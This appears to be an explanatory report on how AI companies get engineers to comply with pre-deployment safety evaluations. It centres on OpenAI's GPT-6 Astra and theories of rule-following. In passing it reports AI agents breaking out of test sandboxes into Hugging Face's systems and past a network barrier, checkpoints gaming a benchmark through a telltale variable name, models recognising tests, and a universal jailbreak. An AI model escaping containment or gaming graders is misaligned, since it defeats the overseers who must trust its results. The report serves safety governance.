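# Getting engineering teams to comply with safety evaluation requirements before deployment

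## What a safety evaluation asks of an engineering team

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities, harmful behavior or weak safeguards before its developer decides whether to deploy it. Testers may check whether the model could help a novice produce a pathogen, whether it can break into well-defended computers, or whether it stays within the limits its operators set. In September 2023, companies began publishing policies in which they commit to such tests. METR, a research group that also evaluates models, compares twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A common tool is the evaluation gate, a rule that a model may not move to its next stage until specified evaluations are complete and someone with authority has approved the results.

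When a company promises to run safety evaluations, its engineers and researchers do much of the work. They control the model and the computers it runs on, and an evaluation they postpone or do carelessly is of little use, regardless of the policy. A company can teach them why the tests matter, give them a say in the rules, reward them for complying, or police them. Which of these works depends a good deal on what people have to do for the tests, so it helps to follow one evaluation from start to finish.

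### From checkpoint to sign-off

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, along with a safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The model is a good example because the report covers most of the steps.

Training produces a series of checkpoints, saved versions of the model at successive points, and a test result applies to the checkpoint that was tested. The team therefore has to pick one, stop changing it, and store it where evaluators can reach it and it is protected from theft (OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened access to them). If the team waits for the final checkpoint, testing falls between the end of training and the launch, when the schedule is tight. Testing an earlier checkpoint saves time, but the team must then show that the results still hold for the finished model. Developers can test both earlier and final checkpoints. The blogger thezvi,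 in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of a sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of that model, drawn from two partly trained snapshots and the final one.

Next, the evaluators need access to more than the product that customers will see. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, received two Astra checkpoints before release, one of them "helpful-only" (without the usual refusals on biology), plus two configurations with safeguards on. Somebody has to keep all four set-ups running with the right permissions for this one outside group. The access provided can also turn out to be incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that the interface OpenAI gave it left out up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries on long simulated cyberattacks. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for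 Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often have limited access, limited information and little time, and argue that these conditions weaken the tests.

Some evaluators also want engineers' time. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups to work within the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and discussions with the responsible engineers among the things they may receive. One of the groups, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers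 worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full capability in a test, through prompting, tools or further training. It can determine the result. One of OpenAI's tests has sixty multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to create a biological threat. Astra scored 63.33%, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as its warning line. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper bound, the score for the same run rose to 90.00%, above the line. A helpful-only version of the model gets around the refusals, but it takes extra work to produce and isn't reliably stronger, so a careful team tests both. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On a test about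 coronaviruses entering cells, the ordinary Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45.

A schedule for safety evaluation has to allow for more than computing time, because much of the labor visible in the Astra documents went into repairing the tests. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but in at least one task it did so by recalling a different published flaw from memory. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI then built a new set of 20 more recently disclosed flaws. The public grading program for another benchmark could not reliably trace the cause of a crash, so the team added a second AI agent to audit the answers. On a protein-binding test, transcripts showed that interim checkpoints had inferred the number of correct answers from a variable whose name contained "single_true", and OpenAI is retiring that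 test. The schedule also has to include time for human comparison, for which nineteen PhD scientists took one of the biology tests and twelve took another.

A model that can attack computers also needs a test environment it can't escape. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then raised its security requirements, and in August it reported that only some Astra training and evaluation jobs met the new standard. A significant number of workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them, with priority given to safety and alignment work.

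The team then records the results, and mistakes at this step can remain after launch. On September 22, nineteen days after release, OpenAI corrected Astra's published figures on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because the original runs were misconfigured.

Sign-off comes from people senior to the engineering team. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case requires more than a table of scores, so somebody who knows the model has to help write it.

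Late changes mean repeating the whole evaluation sequence. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026, AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across the board. OpenAI said it fixed the problem and its own outside testers confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Fixing the problem was the right response, but it made AISI's finding out of date. A retest takes days at the point in the schedule when the team has the fewest to spare.

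### What the work costs

OpenAI's accounts of Astra give some figures, but most of them cover more than testing. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, a level at which its framework requires safeguards even during development. It had reached that conclusion the previous night, based on expert assessments and a few days of evaluation results. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement. The company says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the original release date was unclear, so it is hard to tell from outside how many of the 27 days were due to the finding.

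Other figures come from the aftermath of security incidents, and it would be a mistake to quote them as the time or computing power a safety evaluation takes. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held one large run until August 28. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for another 11 days after a model in training got past a network barrier on September 20, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives an estimate of 20% extra computing power, but for live monitoring of models at work, not for evaluating them.

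The Astra calendar suggests that running the tests takes less time than responding to them, since a few days of results led to weeks of work on safeguards. Sometimes the developer also postpones the launch. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". For the engineer, every evaluation means friction (the time and effort that complying takes from the person who has to do it). If the test finds something, it also means a delay to a product that she and her colleagues have spent months on, and the more thoroughly she tests, the more likely that delay becomes.

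### Internal and external deployment

Deployment means making a model available for use, either externally, to people outside the company, or internally, for practical work such as writing code. Internal deployment often comes first. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that tests timed for the public launch come too late for several risks. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and an AI agent with unintended goals could sabotage research inside the company. METR still considers testing before public release necessary, but wants dangerous-capability tests before widespread internal use at the latest.

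OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. For Astra, the company introduced alignment evaluations (tests of whether the model acts within its instructions) that the model had to pass before internal use. A period of restricted use then had to follow before staff could use it more broadly as a coding agent. An internal gate like this delays colleagues of the people who must run the tests, whereas an external gate delays customers and planned sales.

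### What counts as compliance

A company complies with an evaluation requirement when its staff do the evaluation, do it on time and do it properly, and the company acts on the result. It can fail at any one of these four while meeting the other three.

A test may not happen. AISI ran four evaluations of how well overseers can monitor Astra's reasoning but did not complete its tests of the model working as an agent, and it noted the limited testing time. Nobody has called that a breach, but if a rule had required both kinds of test, the missing tests would have been the only failure. Timing alone fails when a team runs a thorough evaluation before public launch and acts on the results, but employees have already used the model for two months. Quality alone would have failed in the biology example above if OpenAI had reported 63.33% and stopped, because the test would have been finished on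 schedule and management would have followed the result, but the reassuring number would have been misleading. The last part, acting on the result, fails alone when a sound and punctual evaluation finds that a model exceeds the threshold and the launch goes ahead with nothing changed.

Quality is the hardest of the four to check from outside. A reviewer can confirm from a log that a test ran on a given date, but can't easily tell from it whether the engineer tried hard to make the model succeed.

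### Evasion and override

A requirement can also fail at different levels of the company. Staff can evade it, as when an engineer labels a new checkpoint a minor variant so that the gate doesn't apply, or uses a weak prompt because a strong one might cause trouble. Management can override it by deciding to proceed even though it hasn't been met. OpenAI's framework lets leadership reject the safety group's recommendations. Rejecting one isn't necessarily an override, since the advice might be to go ahead, but an override could happen at this point.

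Evasion and override need different remedies. Better tools, training, rewards and monitoring can all reduce evasion, but they do little about an executive who has read the results and launches anyway. That takes a body with power over the executive, such as a board, a regulator or an outside assessor free to publish. In practice, evasion and override can be hard to tell apart. If a manager fixes a launch date that leaves two days for a ten-day test, and the engineer cuts corners to meet it, the record will show evasion by the engineer even though the manager's schedule caused it.

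### Four methods and the evidence on them

Education is training and explanation meant to make staff able and willing to comply. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes September 2026 guidelines in which OpenAI advises developers to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, and explains that this is meant to keep models from evading the monitors that read that reasoning. An engineer who knows this can avoid showing the reasoning to a grader, which she might not otherwise have recognized as a mistake.

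Participation means that the staff who must comply with a requirement help design or run it. For example, the engineers who run training jobs might help set the score at which a job must stop. Incentives are rewards in pay, promotion, performance review or standing that depend on compliance. A promotion committee could, for instance, give a well-run evaluation the same credit as a shipped feature.

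Enforcement uses monitoring, technical blocks, vetoes and sanctions to make non-compliance difficult or penalize it. According to IT之家, OpenAI's "Control Room" can stop a research job from producing more model output within 35 seconds of a stop order, and it is built into shared infrastructure, so teams don't each need their own off switch. An evaluation gate could work the same way, with the serving system blocking any checkpoint that lacks approval. Companies also combine enforcement with other methods. A compulsory course with a penalty for missing it is both education and enforcement, so it is hard to tell which one produced the result.

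The evidence on these methods comes in several kinds, each with different uses and limits. Theory can predict when a method will backfire, but not by how much. Written rules show what a company expects of its staff, not whether they do it. Case histories show how a failure came about, though outsiders mostly hear of the failures that leaked. People in interviews and surveys can explain their reasons, but they may be tempted to make themselves look good. Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, but they usually involve a short task with little at stake. Company records cover real work over months or years, during which several things tend to change at once. Other fields, such as medicine, have had compulsory checks for far longer, but a check that takes a surgical team minutes may not teach us much about one that can delay a product for weeks.

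A published compliance rate would be more useful than most of this. To calculate one, a company would have to count every checkpoint that should have passed a gate, then report how many had the required tests, on time and with adequate elicitation, and how often it acted on the results. METR compares what companies promise. As of December 2025, seven of the twelve policies addressed full elicitation, nine addressed the timing of evaluations, and all twelve included something on accountability. None of the nine elements METR compares is a company's record of following its own rules. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that it paused workloads that did not comply with its new internal safeguards until they did. This is evidence that someone acted on non-compliance, but the statement includes neither the number of those workloads nor the total, so readers cannot calculate a rate from it.

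## Theories of why technical staff follow or evade a rule

An engineer might do a required evaluation because she fears the penalty for skipping it, because she thinks the people who wrote the rule are fair, or because she has come to care about the test herself. She might neglect it because her bonus depends on something else, or because her team has skipped the same steps for so long that the shortened evaluation looks complete. Each explanation is based on a theory, and the theories lead to different advice on education, participation, incentives and enforcement. The theories come from research on crime, offices, classrooms and the space shuttle, so applying them to an AI company takes some guesswork.

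### Deterrence

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats breaking a rule as a choice. A person commits an offense if she expects more utility from it than from the best other use of her time. In this model, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits rather than in their basic motives. Becker writes the expected utility of an offense as p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where Y is the gain, f is the punishment in money terms and p is the probability of conviction. Raising p or f makes the offense less attractive.

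For an engineer, the gain from skipping an evaluation is mainly the friction she avoids. Suppose she complies if

c ≤ v + r + p·s

Suppose an engineer complies with an evaluation requirement when c < v + r + ps, where c is friction, v is the worth she sees in the evaluation, r is any reward for doing it, p is the chance that someone detects evasion, and s is the sanction if they do. This inequality and the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. If c = 10, v = 3, r = 0, p = 0.2 and s = 20, the right-hand side is 3 + 0 + 4 = 7, which is less than 10, so she evades. If the company checks more often and p rises to 0.4, the sum is 3 + 0 + 8 = 11, and she complies.

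Judges commonly believe that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. In Becker's model this holds only for offenders who like risk. The inequality assumes an engineer who is indifferent to risk, so only the product p·s matters, and leaving p at 0.2 while raising s to 40 would also give 11. Because detection costs money, the cheapest policy against such engineers would be to catch almost nobody and punish those few very severely. An employer can't raise the penalty far, because dismissal is close to the worst it can do. People are also reluctant to impose severe penalties. Becker mentions this problem with judges and juries, and a manager who has only one engineer who understands the serving system has even more reason to ignore a violation.

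Becker's p is the probability of conviction, which requires proof as well as suspicion. In an evaluation, it is much higher for a missing test than for a careless one. Suppose running the test accounts for 4 of the 10 units of friction and careful elicitation for the other 6, and the chance of detection is 0.9 for skipping the test but 0.05 for halfhearted elicitation. With s at 20, the threat contributes 18 toward running the test, far more than the 4 units of friction. It contributes only 1 toward careful elicitation. Even if all 3 points of v go to the quality of the test, the total is 4, which is less than the 6 units of friction, so she runs the test on time but does it badly.

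Deterrence theory allows some role for education. Becker lists law-abidingness among the other influences on the number of offenses and suggests that education might increase it, which would raise v in the inequality. He doesn't explain what produces v, which has to make up most of the sum when work is hard to inspect.

### Legitimacy and fair procedure

*Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (Tyler, 2005) is mainly about why employees follow a rule even when nobody would find out if they broke it. Tyler, a psychologist, calls this voluntary deference and distinguishes it from ordinary compliance. He argues that it depends on employees believing that the company is entitled to have its rules obeyed, which he calls legitimacy, and that the rules agree with their own moral values.

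People who agree with a rule's purpose may still break it. Tyler notes that it is hard to make people obey when they see the forbidden act as harmless, and gives illegal software copying as an example. An engineer may believe in testing for biological risks and still see nothing wrong with skipping a retest on a checkpoint she considers practically identical to the last one. A company could try to change her mind by showing her a case in which a small change to a model changed its test results.

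Tyler argues that legitimacy comes chiefly from fair procedure. Employees judge the quality of decisions (whether they are neutral, factual and consistent) and the quality of treatment (whether people in authority respect them and their rights). They judge both the company's formal rules and their own supervisors' conduct in these two ways, which gives four components. None requires that they like the outcome. An engineer whose launch slips by three weeks may accept the delay if the company fixed the threshold in advance, applied it equally to a more important team's model, and answered her objections. She may not accept it if the test is faulty. Engineers are well placed to notice a broken grading program, and they would see a delay caused by one as a decision without a factual basis.

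This makes some participation useful. Tyler counts a chance to be heard as part of fair procedure, but he also says that fair procedures need not involve wide employee participation. A company that consults every engineer about a gate and then exempts its flagship model would probably lose more legitimacy than one that consults a few and applies the rule evenly.

Tyler accepts that monitoring and sanctions influence behavior but doubts the influence is strong. He and his colleague Steven Blader estimate from a workplace study that incentives explain only about a tenth of the variation in employees' behavior. He also objects that surveillance shows employees that the company distrusts them, and that they become less committed when they focus on avoiding punishment. They also have a reason to hide what they do, so the company needs more surveillance. If doubling p to 0.4 in the example also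 lowers v from 3 to 1, the sum becomes 1 + 0 + 8 = 9, and the engineer evades again.

The sum of 9 is still higher than the original 7, because the extra monitoring added 4 points and took away 2, so she is closer to complying but still does not comply. The monitoring would do net harm only if v fell by more than 4, to below −1, which would mean she considered the evaluation worse than useless. How much the side effects matter therefore depends on how far v falls, and the theory has no figure for that.

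Reducing friction avoids the problem. If p stays at 0.2 and better tools reduce c from 10 to 6, the original sum of 7 is enough, with no extra punishment. The reduction has to come from making the work easier, for example by providing a ready-made test environment, and not from shortening the test. A company can also reduce c by requiring less elicitation, but it then gets full compliance with a worse evaluation.

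Letting v change creates a problem that Becker wanted to avoid. FindLaw's entry on the economics of crime says he assumed stable preferences so that analysts couldn't explain away a failed prediction by claiming that people's tastes had changed. If analysts can assume that v drops whenever monitoring fails and holds steady whenever it works, the inequality fits every possible result, so they have to measure v separately, before and after monitoring starts. Surveys have at least compared the two accounts. In one of the two surveys that Blader and Tyler describe for NYU Stern, monitoring and sanctions influenced ordinary compliance more than legitimacy and shared values did.

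### Self-determination theory

Tyler adds ethical motives to Becker's rewards and punishments. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan (2008) question whether these motives can be added together. They point out that most theories treat motivation as a single quantity and assume that more of it produces better results. Their self-determination theory distinguishes kinds of motivation. People with controlled motivation act because of outside pressure, such as a reward or a threat, while people with autonomous motivation act willingly, either because the work interests them or because they have adopted somebody else's demand as their own.

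Few engineers will enjoy rerunning a misconfigured benchmark, so it matters whether they can adopt the demand as their own. According to Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996), in *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning*, people adopt outside demands more readily in settings that meet three psychological needs: autonomy (the sense of acting by one's own choice), competence (the sense of being able to do the thing well) and relatedness (connection with other people). In an evaluation, engineers might have autonomy if they decide how to get the most out of the model, even though they have no say in whether the test happens. Competence would require training and tools that work. Relatedness might come from sitting with the evaluators for a week instead of receiving their requests through a ticketing system.

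Deci and Ryan base these conclusions on laboratory experiments and field studies, but they were writing about learning, and a student who loses interest in a subject is in a different position from an engineer three days from a launch. They would presumably say that a compulsory gate can still leave engineers with autonomy, because a person can endorse a rule she isn't free to ignore, as most drivers do with traffic lights. That seems right for engineers who already think the test is worthwhile, but for those who don't, a choice of prompting methods adds only a little autonomy.

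If self-determination theory is correct, the inequality omits the effect of motive on the quality of the work. An engineer who reaches 11 with 3 points of conviction and 8 of fear counts as compliant, and so does one who reaches 11 on conviction alone. The theory predicts that the frightened engineer will produce a test that passes inspection, while the convinced one is more likely to read the transcripts closely enough to catch a flaw like the telltale variable name in one of OpenAI's tests of Astra. The theory therefore supports education that gives reasons and builds skill, and participation that leaves real choices open. It also suggests caution about payment and punishment, which can reduce people's own willingness to do something. Researchers have tested this effect, called crowding out, in controlled experiments.

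### Why launch bonuses hurt evaluations

The engineer also has a product to ship, and her pay or promotion may depend on when it ships. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents argued that a fixed wage would be better because they feared teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills on the exam.

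In the version of the model that fits best here, the worker divides her attention between launch work and evaluation quality, and the burden on her depends only on the total attention she gives. The launch date is easy to observe, but the effort she puts into elicitation is hard to measure.

Suppose she is content to work 40 hours a week for a flat salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. If the company asks for 25 hours on the launch and 15 on the evaluation, it gets them. Now the company adds a bonus for launching early, worth $50 to her for each hour of launch work (these numbers are invented too). Moving an hour from the evaluation to the launch tires her no more than before and earns her an extra $50, so she moves all 15. She will also work past 40 hours, until the fatigue of another hour outweighs the $50, and she will spend that additional time on the launch as well. The company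 sees an earlier launch and a harder-working engineer, but it can't see the elicitation she skipped.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, so that the employer gains nothing if the worker ignores it, the best bonus on the measured task is zero. Their example is a home remodeler whose client can tell whether he finishes on time but can't measure his courtesy or attention to detail. Most AI companies don't meet this condition, because they can earn a good deal from a badly tested model, but the result does apply to a company that would truly regard such a launch as worthless.

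In the more general case, the best bonus rate on launch work is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the company of a little more launch work and a little more evaluation work. C₁₂ measures how much doing more of one task raises an engineer's personal cost of doing more of the other, and C₂₂ measures how quickly her cost of additional evaluation work rises as she does more of it. When the tasks compete for her time, C₁₂ is positive, and the more valuable the evaluation is, the smaller the launch bonus should be. When the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative, and a launch bonus encourages better evaluation. This might be true of a team that uses its test environment to find both product bugs and dangerous capabilities, which gives a company a reason to build shared tools.

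Rewarding engineers for evaluation too gives them a reason to complete many tests quickly, because a company can only reward what it can measure, such as the number of tests completed by a certain date. Paying them when the model passes would be worse, since they would earn more by failing to find problems. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography students answers from a statewide test in order to improve her own performance rating.

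Their model supports two other remedies. One is to reduce the reward for launching, which has much the same effect as raising the reward for evaluation when both tasks draw on the same hours. That reward includes promotion as well as cash, so abolishing a launch bonus changes little if the company still promotes the people who ship first.

The other remedy is to split the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure ones to another, even when the two have identical abilities. The first worker can then have strong incentives because she has no hard-to-measure duties to neglect, while the second gets closer to a flat salary. For an AI company, this means separate evaluators whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. The separation can't be complete, because the evaluators still need the product team to provide a stable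 checkpoint, full access and answers to their questions. This help is hard to measure, so a strong launch bonus encourages the product team to answer slowly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers often find it easier to forbid an activity than to limit it, as when offices ban personal phone calls, and that such bans are most useful where performance is hard to measure. By the same reasoning, a company could use a gate that stops launch work on a checkpoint during its evaluation. The team would then have less to gain from rushing or ignoring the evaluators, though it could still press them to finish.

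The model assumes that hours are fully interchangeable and that the engineer doesn't care which task she does. Engineers often do care, and one with a high v won't abandon the evaluation for $50 an hour. Accounting for this preference leaves the predicted direction of the effect unchanged, but the model no longer predicts that evaluation work disappears completely.

### Normalization of deviance

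An engineer who shifts her hours from the evaluation to the launch presumably knows that the evaluation is suffering. But in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described people who broke a safety standard without thinking they were doing so. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) retells the case and applies her idea to AI companies.

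On January 27, 1986, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued in an emergency teleconference with NASA against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold weather would cause the O-ring seals in the booster rockets to fail. They were overruled, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had been documenting erosion of the seals for years, but each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. After repeated delays, the burden of proof had also shifted to the people who wanted to wait, who now had to show that the launch was unsafe.

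Barkett and colleagues stress that the managers were competent and sincerely believed the launch was safe, unlike the "amoral calculator", who breaks a rule whenever the benefits outweigh the costs. The person in Becker's model is close to this calculator, so the inequality can capture only part of what went wrong at NASA. For the engineer with better tools, c is 6 and the sum is 7. If v falls by half a point after every launch that causes no visible harm, the sum goes to 6.5, then 6, then 5.5, and she stops complying after the third launch, although the rule and the sanction haven't changed. Vaughan's idea goes further, because it implies that the team may gradually come to regard a two-day test as the full evaluation. Everyone then complies with the rule as they understand it, and the records show no violations.

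The paper names four mechanisms. *Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle. *False assurance from prior success* means taking the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, as when a company concludes from an uneventful deployment that its tests were good enough. *Structural secrecy* is the loss of information between departments and levels of management, even when no one hides it. A worrying test result may therefore never reach the person who approves the launch. *Erosion of independent oversight* happens as overseers grow closer to the people they oversee. The paper describes this as perhaps the most advanced of the four in AI, because the companies define, run and enforce their own evaluations.

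Another of their cases resembles the problem of checkpoints. Boeing modified its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, so it could certify the 737 MAX as a variant and spare airlines expensive simulator training. During development, it gave a minor piece of flight software more and more authority and judged each change acceptable. Two of the aircraft crashed after that software repeatedly pushed their noses down. An AI team that calls each new checkpoint a small update to the last approved one could likewise end up with a model very different from the one it first evaluated, even if no one lies.

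The evidence that this is happening in AI companies is thin, as Barkett and colleagues admit. They chose cases that investigators had documented thoroughly, so all of them ended in disaster, and they can't show how often similar drift ends harmlessly. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry examined, but those studies were designed to apply the concept. Departures of safety researchers and revisions to company policies fit the theory, but they also fit a company that is learning from experience. Barkett and colleagues propose checking what policy revisions follow, which should be new safety information if companies are learning and competitors' moves if deviance is becoming normal. Nobody has yet made this comparison.

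### What the theories predict for each method

| | Education | Participation | Incentives | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Helps if staff come to value the test or expect detection | Helps if staff find ways to cut friction | Rewards for compliance work | Works if detection and sanctions are strong enough |
| Legitimacy | Helps if it shows that the rule is reasonable | Helps if the company listens and decides fairly | Have some effect but build no loyalty | Costs trust, less so if even-handed |
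| Self-determination | Helps if it gives reasons and skills | Helps if it leaves real choices | May weaken people's own reasons | Tends to produce minimal effort |
| Multitask incentives | Does little against a strong launch bonus | No direct prediction | Launch rewards should be weaker | Limits on competing work help |
| Normalization of deviance | Helps staff recognize drift but isn't enough | Helps if dissenters have formal standing | Production pressure should be lower | Needs authority independent of the launch |

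Some of these entries are inferences, since only Barkett and colleagues had AI evaluations in mind. The theories differ most on enforcement, partly because the word is broad. Tyler's examples are mostly surveillance, such as cameras and monitored phone calls. A serving system that refuses to run unapproved checkpoints will almost certainly catch a skipped test, without anyone watching the engineer at work. It should therefore damage trust less than monitoring does, although it does not improve the quality of elicitation.

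Participation looks good in most rows, but normalization of deviance is a reason for caution. If a team has slowly lowered its standard, asking its members to help write the requirement may make the lower standard official. Someone from outside the team would also have to take part.

### When the engineer is not the one who decides

The inequality describes one engineer deciding alone, but an evaluation depends on several people, including whoever freezes the checkpoint, maintains access and runs the elicitation. If five people each independently do their part properly 90% of the time, all five do so only 59% of the time.

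Often a manager makes the decision. Suppose her v is also 3, but her c is 50 because a delay would make her miss the quarter's launch target, and her p·s is 0 because she has the authority to grant exceptions and breaks no rule by doing so. She will launch unless someone above her eases the target or removes her authority to grant exceptions.

Tyler says he is writing about companies whose leaders want employees to follow the rules. When leaders don't want this, as seems to have been the case at Enron, he says regulation depends on outsiders such as lawyers, accountants and government regulators. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that the employer values the unmeasured task and designs pay to protect it. An employer who cared only about the launch date would have no reason to avoid a large launch bonus.

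The *Challenger* engineers did speak up, so better motivation on their part would not have stopped the launch. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship, with a power to halt deployment that managers in that chain cannot override. They also want companies to answer safety objections in writing. Their account of Boeing suggests that such independence is hard to keep. The Federal Aviation Administration was a separate body with legal authority over Boeing, but it left much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees, and the agency's managers overruled their own engineers.

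## What company policies and laws require of staff

AI companies' policies cover in detail which tests a model must undergo, but only briefly cover the people who run them. Most of the text on how management says it gets staff to comply is about enforcement. A few clauses mention participation, and pay, promotion and training in evaluation are nearly absent. OpenAI's recent documents cover staff duties in the most detail. The company wrote most of them after the summer of 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

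### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because AI developers will struggle to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

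According to 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training team has to explain how it checks training data and graders for flaws that reward cheating, how it secures the sandbox (the sealed environment in which the model runs), and how it monitors the model for misbehavior. The team also tracks whether the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, because this could make any later safety evaluation misleading.

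Another employee then looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. This is close to Barkett and colleagues' recommendation that companies answer safety objections in writing, and it is the clearest case of participation in OpenAI's published rules. The report's value depends on who writes it, because a close colleague who will soon need the same favor may be lenient. 卜淑情 also mentions no requirement that the team's response satisfy the objector.

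The safety case next goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of stopping an unsafe run. If they judge independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one stops it. If they all rely on the same summary and feel the same pressure to proceed, that chance could fall to nearly 50%. Individual vetoes also stop more sound runs. If each reviewer had a 10% chance of mistakenly vetoing a sound run, three independent reviewers would stop 27% of sound runs.

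thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and members of the technical staff to the list, so that the vetoes don't all sit at one level of management. An engineer who has seen the sandbox fail can put her concern in a dissent report, but she can't stop the run with it. There is also an overlap between the people who review a run and those who lead it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that research heads and research vice presidents in charge of training should answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and that their performance reviews should take account of both. A research head might therefore hold a veto over her own run.

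The performance reviews are the only incentive in the guidelines. OpenAI expects them to make training teams take the initiative on safety, presumably because a manager whose review depends on the safety case will give her staff time to work on it. For managers with launch targets, this addresses the problem better than bonuses for engineers would. How well it works depends on how much weight safety has relative to research progress, and on what the company measures. If a manager's rating falls with every incident, she has a reason to want fewer incidents on record, whereas a rating based on how quickly and openly she responds would encourage her to report them.

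The automatic pause in the September guidelines depends less on staff goodwill, because the affected run stops if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a set deadline. Under an earlier rule, from August, someone had to stop the run, possibly against the wishes of her colleagues. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and that for likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expected teams to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The August rule covered all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Both rules put the burden on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what happened before the *Challenger* launch.

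An engineer who wants to keep a run going could avoid an automatic pause by acknowledging every alert without investigating it, since acknowledging an alert takes seconds and investigating it may take hours. The August rule is stricter on this point because it requires a finding that the alert is false. A company could use both the rule and the automatic pause.

Some of OpenAI's guidelines are closer to education. OpenAI wants employees to get regular updates during an investigation of a serious incident. Employees can also request the original transcripts and samples from the misbehaving model through set channels. An engineer who reads how a model got around a barrier may take the next sandbox test more seriously. OpenAI also wants to publish the findings afterward and to tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

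### How far the guidelines apply

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI excluded internal and external deployment, so the dissent report and the vetoes aren't part of a safety evaluation before launch. They are still relevant because they show how OpenAI tries to make technical staff follow a safety procedure, and because a model that never finishes training can't be deployed.

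It is also unclear how much of the procedure is in force. OpenAI wrote in September that it was still working on a framework to codify the practices, and 卜淑情 reports that the company was applying the recommendations internally and expected to change them in the following weeks. By November 18, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. In its agreements with outside assessors that month, it promised one of them safety-case documentation, so some evidently exists. None of this shows that every run now has a dissent report or that anyone has used a veto.

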